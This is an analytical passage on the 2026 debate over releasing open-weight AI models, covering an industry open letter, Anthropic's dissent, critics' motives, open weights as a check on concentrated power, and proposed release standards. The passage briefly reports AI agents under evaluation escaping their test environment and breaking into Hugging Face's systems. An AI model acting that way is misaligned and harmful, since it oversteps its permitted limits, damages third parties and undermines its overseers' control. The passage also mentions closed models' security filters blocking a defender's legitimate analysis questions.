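The broadest defence of open weights in 2026 was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies had signed by early August, as Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not argue that recipients are therefore responsible for what happens. They argue that open models lower costs, strengthen competition, and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix problems in models they can examine.

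This is a better argument than the claim that disclosure discharges responsibility, because the signatories admit the risk and give reasons for accepting it. But those reasons support open models in general, not any particular release. The benefit of outside examination is also limited, because outsiders usually find a flaw in the weights only after attackers have the weights too.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is especially worried about biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence against it could take years. He wants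 mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei argues that a releaser must first find out what its model can do, so disclosing only what it already knows does not discharge its duties. He also observes that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop misuse, because legitimate businesses are rarely the ones misusing them. Warnings would not stop criminals from misusing a model either.

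Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and that critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks fear rules that entrench the largest firms. The letter's supporters also have interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. But commercial interest doesn't always predict a company's position. Google and OpenAI joined the letter even though they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

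### Open weights as protection against concentrated power

According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated. If a few companies control the best AI, they can decide who uses it, for what and at what price. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and compares the alternative to being a company's serf.

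In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions triggered the security filters of closed models. Hugging Face therefore needed a model that no company could stop it from using.

This argument is a problem for anyone who proposes hosted access as the safer option. Hosting a model on the company's servers may preserve nearly all the model's benefits for a patient who needs a voice, but it can't give users independence from the company. For powerful general-purpose models, open release may therefore have a benefit that no safer form of release provides.

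But the argument is weaker for a specialised speech model, which has little effect on who holds power. It is also compatible with a delay of several months, provided the delay ends. A releaser also has to count benefits the same way it counts risks. If it calls its model's risk small because similar open models already exist, it can't also take credit for preventing a monopoly that those models already prevent.

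The *Astral Codex Ten* post is neutral about open weights and would let events show how dangerous they are. It predicts that early hacks will be damaging but survivable and that governments will react quickly afterwards, so it would save political effort for dangers where society might not survive the first disaster. It admits that this sounds callous. This advice is for campaigners, and it doesn't license a company to ignore a danger it could reduce. If society does choose to learn from the first victims, it has a strong reason to compensate them, because their losses teach a lesson that benefits everyone else.

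Each developer now decides for itself whether it has done enough. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could only take their word that the models were safe. They propose shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, including, in the most dangerous fields, limiting access to verified users. Outsiders could then check whether a releaser had investigated and reduced the risks as well as described them. Such standards could also create the barriers to competition that Sacks fears. Exempting less capable models, as in the industry proposals that Amodei welcomes, would spare hobbyists and university laboratories, but a new company with a powerful model would still have to pay for the tests.
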